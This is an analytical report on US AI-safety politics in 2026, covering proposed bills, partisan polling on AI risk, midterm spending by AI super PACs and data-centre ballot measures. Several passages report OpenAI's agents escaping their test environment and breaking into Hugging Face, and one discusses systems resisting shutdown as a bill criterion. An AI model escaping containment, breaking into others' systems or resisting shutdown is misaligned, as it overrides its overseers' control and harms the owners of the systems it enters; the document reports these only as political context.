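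Sanders and Casar's bill would go much further than the others. It would ban training, modifying or fine-tuning any system that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. That threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order. After the pause, companies would need the department's permission to build such systems and its approval to release them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Some people who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

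The Hindustan Times calls the bill's idea of superintelligence vague. The sponsors' criteria include accelerating AI research, breaking into secured systems, and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down. If any one of these were enough, the ban might already cover the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which nobody would call superintelligent. If a system had to meet all of them, regulators might recognise it only after it had resisted a shutdown. The bill needs to specify how many criteria a system must meet, because that would determine whether the bill restricts today's products or bans a future one.

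Every proposal in the table has a Republican among its lead sponsors except the superintelligence ban from Casar and Sanders. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) calls the two "leading progressives". Bannon and Sanders could share a stage, but neither Crowell & Moring nor The Standard lists a Republican sponsor of Sanders's bill.

Brad Carson runs Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI regulation with Anthropic's backing. He thinks a bill that can win support from both parties will need compromises on how easily the government could shut down a model, and on whether to cover only catastrophic risks or also matters such as liability and children's chatbots. Whether the bill should override state laws is also in dispute.

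### Why the Senate talks stalled

The proposal from Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had the best prospects, since Thune, as majority leader, decides what reaches the Senate floor. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that, as of 10 September, senators might introduce a bill the following week. A draft would have imposed a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm) and overridden state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

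Trump's posts appeared on 14 September. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that two days later the chance to act before the election was essentially gone. Thune now said there was no urgency. He accused Democrats of politicising the issue and of holding up an older bill that the Commerce Committee had passed in 2024. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by the end of the month it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a new bill before the election.

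This sequence is consistent with the president having scared off his own party's negotiators, but it is weak evidence that he did. Congress rarely passes a major law a few weeks before an election. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, a proposal that had divided Republicans in 2025 and cost the first House draft much of its support. Democrats who expected to win in November also had a reason to wait for better terms. The posts probably made a difficult bill harder to pass.

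### The White House accord and the new Congress

On 29 September, while the Senate talks were stuck, Trump signed a voluntary accord on AI with Altman, Amodei, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. It provides mainly for internal and external auditors to assess safety and leaves room for later regulation, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

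The accord gave Republicans a position between calling the risk a hoax and voting for a law, and it was close to what Johnson had recommended. Outside auditors were a real concession from a president who had said two weeks earlier that the only guardrail AI needed was a smart president. But a company can abandon a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive, which is when the promise matters most. Nat Purser, whose institute wants compulsory audits, told AP that oversight was getting harder because the models were becoming more powerful and their behaviour more difficult to explain.

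Then Democrats won both houses of Congress. In November, Cruz said he hoped the two parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. More than two dozen House members joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. One of its three chairs is Nathaniel Moran of Texas, the Republican behind the House kill-switch bill. Lau and colleagues reported that the caucus's members plan to write bills and help Congress respond when an AI system malfunctions. Trahan meanwhile wanted the FRONTIER Act to require disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

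As of 4 December, AP found no consensus on what a final law should contain. It reported that some Republicans had joined Democrats in proposing to slow AI down, but did not name them. Any law passed before 2029 would also normally need Trump's signature. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release, which would put him at odds with Sanders's bill and possibly with the required testing in Hawley's.

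Members of both parties have agreed more easily on issues related to AI safety than on AI safety itself. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up a bill on energy permits that would also protect households from the cost of powering data centres. The House had passed its own bill on data centres' electricity costs in September, about two days after Trump's posts, but did not act on the safety bills.

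The parties also came together that month over selling China the chips used to train AI. In December 2025 the Trump administration had agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its advanced chips to approved Chinese customers. In November 2026 a House Republican released records showing that by May officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had yet shipped. Johnson and Jeffries both supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Such restrictions could slow China down without slowing American laboratories, so a Republican can vote for them and still believe that loss of control is a hoax.

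## Do Republican and Democratic voters disagree about AI, and is the gap growing?

Republicans in Congress deciding whether to contradict Trump had to guess what their own voters thought. In 2026 polls, Republican voters were less worried about AI than Democratic voters, but most Republicans still wanted the government to keep it under human control. This difference between the parties is new, and for several years before it, Republicans were more worried than Democrats.

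### How the parties traded places

Pew Research Center has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The table shows the share who were more concerned, from Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

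| Year | Republicans | Democrats | All adults | More concerned party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | 37% | Republicans, by 14 points |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | 38% | Republicans, by 14 |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | 52% | Republicans, by 13 |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | 51% | Republicans, by 9 |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | 50% | Democrats, by 1 (a tie) |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | 52% | Democrats, by 7 |

Republicans and Democrats were equally concerned about AI in daily life in a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) called this a notable shift from earlier years.

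These figures are evidence against the idea that worrying about AI was left-wing. AI safety got that reputation in Washington from effective altruists and Democratic donors, many of whom were left-wing, but ordinary Republicans were more wary of AI than ordinary Democrats at the time.

Pew asks about daily life, so a Republican who distrusted AI in 2021 may have been thinking of censorship or lost jobs. But voters were not divided by party over extinction either. In July 2023, YouGov polled 1,001 people for the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours a cautious approach to AI. About three in four Democrats and the same share of Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023).

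Concern about AI in Pew's surveys rose by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT spread. Between 2023 and 2026, it fell by 10 points among Republicans and rose by 10 among Democrats, while the figure for all adults was 52% in both years. This is close to pure partisan sorting, since Democrats replaced Republicans as the more concerned party without the country as a whole becoming more or less worried. Whether the gap is growing depends on the starting year. It shrank from 2023 to 2025 and has grown since, but in 2026 it was still only about half as wide as in 2023.

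Most of this shift almost certainly came from people who changed their opinion but stayed in their party. For party switching to explain it, roughly one in ten members of each party would have had to swap places with someone of the opposite view within three years, assuming the parties are about equal in size.

As fewer Republicans were mainly concerned about AI, the share who felt equally concerned and excited rose from 31% in 2023 to 40% in 2026. The share who were more excited than concerned barely changed, from 9% to 10%.

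Pew Research Center found that concern about AI rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026 among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. Moderates in both parties hardly changed. Zaller's model predicts something like this, because committed liberals and conservatives tend to follow politics more closely. But Pew grouped people by ideology rather than by how closely they follow politics, so the match is only approximate.

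### Why Democrats became more worried

All of the rise in Democrats' concern about AI since 2023 came after the 2024 survey. Jobs seem to be part of the reason. The share of Democrats who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 58% in 2024 to 75% in 2026, while the Republican share went from 70% to 68%. A Quinnipiac University poll in March 2026 found a total similar to Pew's, with seven in ten Americans expecting AI to cut jobs.

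Politics probably contributed to Democrats' growing worry about AI, since Republicans saw the same systems improve without becoming more worried. Technology executives had sided with Trump, which gave Democrats a new reason to dislike the technology those executives were building.

People may also worry more about almost anything when the other party holds the White House, as they did with the budget deficit under Bush and Obama. Republicans were more concerned about AI than Democrats under Biden, and Democrats are more concerned under Trump. The Pew series covers only one change of president, so we can't use it to separate this effect from that of the industry's move to the right. If a Democrat wins in 2028 and Republicans become the more worried party again, the White House explanation will be much more plausible.

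Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* found a similar shift with a different question. In December 2025, 63% of 1,001 registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points from two years earlier. The share rose 13 points among liberals and 10 among Democrats.

### The polls of autumn 2026

Several pollsters surveyed Americans in the weeks after Trump's posts of 14 September. CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September and found that most worried about AI acting on its own to harm people. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that people's views "don't closely follow age or partisanship".

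A YouGov poll for *The Economist* from 18 to 21 September found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious" (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

The same company reached these two conclusions within a week, and both may be right, because Republicans may be nearly as likely as Democrats to worry about AI but worry less intensely. 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call the risks "very serious", a gap of 24 points. Suppose another 30% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans call them "somewhat serious" (these two figures are invented). Then 83% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans are worried, and the gap is 4 points.

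In early October the Los Angeles Times published an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats said it was too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

In a poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos from 9 to 13 October, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of AI causing human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Those Republicans gave this rating a month after their president had called the risk a hoax.

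Two surveys from the summer add questions about policy. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 adults from 16 June to 19 July (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). AIPI surveyed 1,007 likely voters, according to Cawley's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (June 2026).

| What people said in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) | Poll |
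|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk that AI will increase economic inequality | 66% | 36% | 30 | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October, in The Pulse of NH |
| AI is developing too fast | About three-quarters | About half | About 25 | AP-NORC, October, in the Los Angeles Times |
| AI's risks are "very serious" | 53% | 29% | 24 | *Economist*/YouGov, September, from YouGov |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July |
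| High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October, in The Pulse of NH |
| AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | 16 | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October, in The Pulse of NH |
| High risk that people lose the ability to make their own decisions | 68% | 55% | 13 | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October, in The Pulse of NH |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 56% | 49% | 7 | Pew Research Center, June |
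| AI should have a guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% | 5 | AIPI, June, in Cawley |
| Congress should address loss of control | 87% | 82% | 5 | AIPI, June, in Cawley |
| Companies should not build it until they can control it | 84% | 83% | 1 | AIPI, June, in Cawley |
| Safety tests before release should be mandatory | 72% | 72% | 0 | AIPI, June, in Cawley |

### Why the gap depends on the question

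The widest gap in the table is over inequality, which divided the parties long before AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found a similar pattern when it asked how AI would affect different parts of life. On the environment, 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected harm, a gap of 21 points. The gap was only 9 points on privacy (74% and 65%) and children's safety online (66% and 57%), which have divided the parties less in the past. Some of the apparent disagreement about AI is therefore disagreement about inequality or the environment.

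That does not explain the gaps on extinction or on how serious the risks are, since neither party had a position on human extinction. Age also explains little, at least on regulation. Young adults lean Democratic and are more worried in several of these polls. But in the Annenberg survey, the share who said the government had done too little ranged only from 64% to 74% across age groups, so differences in the parties' ages could not produce a 22-point gap.

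Answers to the regulation question are also hard to interpret because "the government" in 2026 meant Trump's government. Democrats who say it has done too little may be judging him as much as AI policy. In a March 2025 survey that Anderson and Bishop describe, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, well above the share who trusted the United States to do so. A third of Republicans trusted the European Union. Asking about a specific rule would better show what each party wants than asking whether the present government is doing enough.

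AIPI's polls ask about specific rules and find almost no gap between the parties. But AIPI campaigns for regulation, and people usually agree to an off switch if nobody mentions its drawbacks. In a June questionnaire, AIPI (2026) introduced one question on testing by telling people that the tests would check whether AI could help with cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. Voters of either party have little reason to object after hearing that list. When nearly everyone agrees, the parties also can't differ by much.

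Still, AIPI's wording does not fully explain the agreement. AP-NORC, which has no such campaign, found that about eight in ten adults, including most people in both parties, thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But hardly anybody favours the opposite, so a question about what people would give up to keep control would be more informative.

In December 2025, a Fox News poll asked voters to choose between careful AI development to manage the risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose rapid development, but majorities in every group preferred the careful approach. CBS News found similarly mixed views in September 2026. Most people thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China, but the general preference was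 to slow development down, and few wanted to stop it completely. It is not obvious how a country could both slow down and stay ahead, and many voters may not have tried to reconcile the two.

Republican voters are thus much closer to Democrats on what companies should have to do than on how alarmed to be. A Republican senator therefore has reason to think that a kill-switch bill would cause him little trouble with his voters. These polls are weaker evidence of how voters would react to a pause, or to a licence that a company might fail to get, because both have visible drawbacks that none of the polls described in detail.

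### Is the gap over extinction growing?

Three polls over three years suggest that the gap between the parties is growing, though the comparison is rough. In July 2023, about three quarters of each party thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. In April 2025, a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll reported by the Cobb County Courier found that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed AI would threaten the future of humanity. By October 2026, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

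The gap between the parties goes from almost nothing to 7 points and then 16, but each pollster asked a different question. "Could eventually" is much easier to agree with than "high risk", so these figures do not show that fear fell by half. The stronger wording may also reveal differences in intensity that were there all along. I think this is weak evidence of a growing gap, though Pew's series also suggests the gap is growing.

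The Amherst pollsters also asked about strict government regulation of AI, which 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported. After controlling for income, age, ideology and other traits, they found that party had no significant effect. But most liberals are now Democrats and most conservatives are Republicans, so controlling for ideology removes much of the difference between the parties. Republican candidates still face a party whose voters support strict regulation less than Democratic voters do.

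Of these pollsters, only Annenberg asked the same question about regulation twice in 2026. Between its February–March and June–July surveys, the share who said the government had done too little rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans. The gap narrowed from 24 points to 22. With about 510 Republicans in each survey, a change of less than roughly 8 points could easily be chance, so the safest reading is that the gap was wide and stayed about the same.

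### Did the "hoax" posts move Republican voters?

If voters adopt the positions of politicians they already like, as Lenz found, Republicans should have become less worried after 14 September. Testing this requires answers, broken down by party, to a poll question asked in the same words before and after that date. No pollster appears to have published such results.

The closest measure is a Reuters/Ipsos question about humankind's future. In autumn 2026, about 62% of Americans feared for it because of AI, roughly the same as in August 2025. But that figure combines voters of all parties, and Pew's total also held steady between 2023 and 2026 while the parties moved 10 points in opposite directions. In the thirteen months between the Reuters/Ipsos polls, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the head of Anthropic warned of worse to come. Those events could have raised fear among Republicans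 while Trump's posts lowered it, and a steady total would not show either effect.

Comparing polls that asked different questions is very little help in judging whether opinion changed. In June, 49% of Republicans told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI, and in October 47% told ABC's pollsters that AI was bad for society, but people can hold one of these opinions without the other. YouGov found a 24-point gap a week after the posts, but Annenberg had already found gaps of that size months earlier, so the YouGov result is not evidence that the posts had an effect.

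There are reasons to expect only a modest effect. AP-NORC found that 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, which is too many to be Democrats alone, and people who disapprove seem less likely to take his word on the risk. Republicans had also just become more opposed to data centres in their own area, while Trump's administration wanted companies to build more of them. In the four months between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to a new local data centre rose from 39% to 54% among Republicans, too large a rise to be chance, and from 57% to 69% among Democrats.

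However, voters' opinions on data centres may be a poor guide to their opinions on loss of control. Voters can see a data centre and their electricity bills, but they can't check for themselves whether AI systems are likely to resist a shutdown. They have to trust someone else's judgement, and many Republicans trust Trump's.

Opinions about AI are also unsettled enough that a president could change them. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both its spring and summer surveys, four months apart. The correlation between their two answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone had kept the same position relative to everyone else. Survey noise explains some of the shortfall, but a fair number of people must have given noticeably different answers the second time.

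Annenberg could best settle the question by surveying that panel again. It could then see whether individual Republicans had changed their answers since July and whether those who follow politics closely had changed most. It would still have to separate the effect of the posts from that of the news around them.

### Worry is not the same as priority

ABC's pollsters asked about five risks, and human extinction came last. Of all adults, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, 65% of it eliminating many jobs, 62% of people losing the ability to make their own decisions, 54% of greater inequality and 33% of extinction. About as many adults, 34%, saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier.

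People mention losing control of AI less often when they have to think of it themselves. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025) reports that 57% of adults rated AI's risks to society as high. When Pew asked this group why, the most common reason, which 27% gave, was that AI would erode human abilities and relationships. Another 18% mentioned false information, and 17%, or about one in ten of all adults, mentioned people's ability to control AI. That last category is broad. It includes a man who worried that society would be too slow to regulate AI, which is a concern about governments more than about what AI might do.

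The Seismic Foundation's ranking in The Philadelphia Inquirer that April also put extinction last. September's warnings do not seem to have changed the order much by October, although nobody has asked the same list of questions throughout.

Yet respondents to AP-NORC's poll rated keeping AI under human control among the most important things the government could do about AI, tied with protecting workers. These results do not really conflict, since most people would say that inspecting aircraft is very important but few would name plane crashes as a main worry. AP-NORC also let people rate as many goals as important as they liked, so nobody had to choose between control and jobs. Only about half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China, which was the argument Republicans in Congress used most against new rules.

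Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told AP that his main concern about AI was job losses, including his own. He also mentioned the *Terminator* films, but said only "I don't know where it's going to land" about that danger. Many voters probably also worry about jobs first. CBS News found that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other ways, so campaigners who start with jobs may find voters willing to listen to their other concerns about AI.

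None of these questions measures how voters weigh AI against prices, immigration or health care. Someone can believe that AI might kill everyone and still vote on the cost of petrol, particularly if neither candidate offers to do anything about AI. Few people in the AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage on the issue, so worried voters had no obvious party to choose. Measuring how much AI affected votes will require the November exit poll.

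### Is the division peculiar to the United States?

Lundgren and Tallberg predicted that people on the left would support government control of AI more than people on the right, but their seven-country survey found no significant difference. Respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal favoured either safety or innovation, put either governments or companies in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally. Respondents were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it favoured safety rather than innovation.

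The researchers tested ideology on all seven countries together, and only 14% of the respondents were American, so the survey could easily miss a division between the American left and right. If the two differed by 14 points and there was no difference anywhere else, the combined difference would be only about 2 points. The test therefore doesn't show that left and right agree within each country, which would mean that the American division comes from the parties rather than from ideology. China, one of the seven, also has no competing parties for voters to sort into.

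They also measured ideology with three questions about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities. A populist conservative who wants the government to protect workers could score on the left of that scale and still vote for Trump.

Their result on general support for regulation has another limitation. People who saw AI as risky were more supportive, and the researchers controlled for perceived risk when they estimated the effect of ideology. But the American polls suggest that party now affects how risky people think AI is. If a Democrat wants regulation because he thinks AI is dangerous, and he thinks so partly because he is a Democrat, the estimated effect of ideology leaves out that influence of his politics and counts it as an effect of perceived risk.

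The survey also ran only six months after Pew found American Democrats and Republicans about equally concerned about AI, so even separate results for the United States might have shown little division. To find out whether the United States is unusual, researchers would need to ask each party's supporters in several democracies the same questions, and repeat them as party leaders take sides.

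## Did it pay to court both parties in the 2026 elections?

The 2026 midterms were the first general election in which groups on both sides of the AI dispute spent heavily on candidates for Congress. Some AI safety advocates supported candidates in both parties, while others mostly attacked Republicans. Democrats won both houses. Most of the Democrats the safety groups supported won and most of the Republicans they supported lost, but almost any group that backed both parties that year would have had the same result.

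### Rival strategies

Leading the Future, the largest industry network, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It consists of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. It wants light federal rules that override state laws. It supports Democrats through a committee called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission. The network copied the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 method of running ads about whatever voters cared about without mentioning crypto, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

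Courting both parties could make the network's ads look inconsistent. Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. In Utah the network praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA", while in Texas it promoted Chris Gober, a Republican, as a "MAGA warrior".

Public First, which wants stricter rules, also works in both parties. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded it (Gold, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, 2025). It has one committee for each party and a third that is bipartisan, and it says it has raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Half of that came from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions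 of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Anthropic gave on the condition that none of its money be spent on elections (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). That condition probably matters less than it seems, because if Anthropic's money covers lobbying and staff, Public First can spend other donors' money on campaigns.

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together wanted to make the AI industry's money a liability for the politicians it supported. Teachers' unions and employees of AI companies fund Guardrails Alliance. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, helps lead Tomorrow Together. *The AI factions* (Gage 2026) describes both groups as believing that the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself. That puts them closer to Hawley's complaint about the companies than to the alignment argument, though trackers count them on the safety side.

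Working with both parties caused problems for the industry. The White House disliked Leading the Future's support for Democrats, and Trump's allies announced a rival group with a claimed $100 million. Nearly three months later, Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found no sign that the group had spent anything. In October, Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic funder, said he would not donate again.

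### How much they spent

AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by 6 November, with $44.4 million from the safety side and $27.9 million from the industry side. These figures come from Gage, who uses a tracker that Transformer built from federal filings.

The industry figure looks too low. Leading the Future alone spent $27.38 million on primaries, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, and about another $10 million on the general election, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Stan also cites a separate tracker's total of $79 million across 68 seats. Public First spent more than $63 million, by its own count, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The safety side probably spent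 more, but by a smaller margin than Gage's figures suggest. The committees' post-election reports, due on 3 December, may change all of these totals.

Other donors spent far more. Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the elections, and the main cryptocurrency super PAC spent $166 million.

### The Manhattan primary

The most expensive fight between the two networks came in June, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District. Alex Bores, a state assembly member, had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and other safety groups brought that total to $19 million, according to Fortune (2026). He lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote.

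Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so voters did not have to choose between a supporter of regulation and an opponent. His win therefore seems a less serious defeat for AI safety than it looks, even though its supporters had spent more than twice as much as their opponents. In his victory speech he told both companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

The industry won, but OpenAI employees objected strongly, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, backed out of giving Leading the Future a second $25 million. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by the end of that month. Public First also cut back. Carson told CNBC in July that it would spend in 50 to 60 races, but it supported 17 candidates for Congress.

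### What happened in November

Of the 48 candidates supported by the industry group Leading the Future, 41 won, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit counted. Of the 17 candidates Public First supported, 10 won. The industry's much better record comes mostly from safe seats.

The candidates Gage names give a better comparison, because most of them ran in contested seats.

| Supported by | Democrats | Republicans |
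|---|---|---|
| Public First | Won: Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania), Scott Wiener (California) | Won: Pete Ricketts (Nebraska). Lost: Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida) |
| Leading the Future | Won: Jared Moskowitz (Florida) | Lost: Darline Graham (South Carolina), Aaron Flint (Montana), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina) |

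Predicting that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose gives the correct result for 12 of these 13 candidates, compared with 8 for predicting that Public First's candidates would win and Leading the Future's would lose.

Florida's 25th District shows this most clearly, because the two networks took opposite sides there. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, the industry's network, had spent over $300,000 on Moskowitz, the Democrat, in the primaries. Public First supported his Republican opponent, Singer, but Moskowitz won.

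Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together claim that all 11 of their targets lost. Both groups attacked Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the 11 targets were ten people, nine of them Republicans. If the races had been independent and each Republican had had an even chance of losing, all nine would have lost only about once in 500 times. But the same national swing affected all the races, and Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

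The tenth target, California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, lost after Guardrails Alliance attacked him and gave his opponent $300,000 in support. It was a very good year for Democrats, so the Democratic wave cannot explain his defeat. But this is only one race, and he may have lost for reasons unrelated to AI.

### South Carolina

Among contested general elections, the industry spent the most on South Carolina's Senate race. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, most of it in the last weeks, to help Darline Graham, the Republican senator whom Trump had picked. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline," won the race.

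Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024. Graham got 46.5% of the vote, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, so Andrews beat her by at most 7 points. The state therefore moved 18 to 25 points towards the Democrats in two years. If the national mood accounted for 15 of those points (an invented figure), the remaining 3 to 10 would have to cover data centres, Graham's weaknesses as a candidate, Andrews's strengths, the advertising on both sides and everything else about the race.

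Even 3 points would matter in a close election, so the nickname may have helped. But Democrats also won Senate seats in Texas, Kansas and Mississippi, so a large swing in a Republican state was not unusual that night. In Mississippi, Leading the Future had also supported the losing Republican, Cindy Hyde-Smith.

### The exit poll

The NBC exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. This is the best evidence that the subject mattered in November, but it doesn't show that AI changed many votes. A lifelong Democrat can call AI a major factor and still vote as she would have anyway. The question also combined AI with data centres, and voters could have had other major reasons.

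Other issues probably mattered more than AI. The president's party usually loses midterm elections, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* reported that the cost of living and the war in Iran had angered voters. Evan Swarztrauber, a Republican technology consultant, said in *Big Tech goes down with GOP*, by McHugh, Sutton and colleagues, that the war and its effects at home were top factors, though he thought the party's ties to "runaway AI" had not helped. Rob Wiblin hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a careers group with roots in effective altruism, and wants much stricter AI rules, but even he ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the issues.

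Some candidates did talk about extinction. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, accused technology billionaires of building bunkers while they warned that their own products could wipe out humanity. Because he attacked the companies' power and repeated their warning in the same sentence, it is hard to tell which of the two appealed to his voters.

### Data centres on the ballot

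Local ballot measures on data centres let voters express an opinion about the AI industry more directly. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counted 41 measures in ten states on 3 November, and the side that wanted new limits or requirements won 40. A later count in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) has 44 wins for restrictions and one for the industry. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) reports that restrictions won 46 of 47 measures across all of 2026.

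The exception in each count is Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than 1,000 people, where voters rejected a rule that would have required public hearings on large industrial projects.

One big advantage of these votes over the races for Congress is that ballot measures carry no party label, so a Republican could restrict data centres without voting for a Democrat. In these places, 77% of voters rejected data centre development, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). But these places are not representative of the country. Local people had started more than half of the measures, so the votes took place mostly where opponents had already organised.

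Many measures were also milder than the headlines suggested. The most common type, especially in the Midwest, capped a facility's power use, usually at 25 megawatts, and some lasted only 180 days. Others were stricter. Two Ohio cities, Urbana and Hubbard, passed outright bans with 76% and 77% of the vote, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. One Kansas measure placed a ten-year ban on facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

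None of these rules depends on what a data centre's computers are doing, so a vote for one is weak evidence of concern about losing control of AI. A 25-megawatt cap applies equally to a building that streams television and one that trains the most capable AI models. Jamil Davis, who organises voters in northern Florida, said that utility bills and data centres came up at almost every door.

Local rules could still slow AI development if enough places passed them. Texas matters more than any town in Ohio because the industry had planned to build much of its capacity there. Its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has called for an immediate moratorium on data centres. A shortage of computing power would give researchers more time to work on alignment, whether or not voters intended that.

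### Which arguments worked with conservatives

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested messages about AI risk on separate focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It used dial tests, in which people turn a dial up or down as they listen so researchers can see which lines they like.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends presenting the case in a particular order:

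1. Present problems, such as lost jobs, data centres, harm to children and lost privacy.
2. A recent event, in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face.
3. Future dangers, from people who misuse AI to AI that threatens people by itself.
4. Specific remedies, such as government tests, incident reports and a kill switch.

The second step was new in August. To establish the danger, the July script quoted warnings from Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. When Engagious replaced the warnings with the Hugging Face story, which most participants had not heard, many were horrified, and talk of future risks no longer seemed like scaremongering to them.

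Conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation, but they liked specific measures much better than "more regulation". Some conservative men worried that rules would bind the United States but not China, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. Participants also supported the measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe. A campaigner who only wants a kill-switch bill may therefore not need to convince anyone that superintelligence is dangerous, although voters who support the bill for other reasons may not defend it when it requires sacrifices.

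The findings are useful for writing speeches, but they are weak evidence about the public. Engagious does not say how many people took part or who paid for the work. It also changed several parts of the script between the two rounds, such as replacing a line that AI makes people "dumber" with one that AI is "dehumanizing", so the improvement may not have come only from the Hugging Face story. The opposing script, which promised better health and longer lives, did badly, but Engagious chose that script too. A proper test would randomly assign many Republicans to hear one version or the other and ask their views again a few weeks later.

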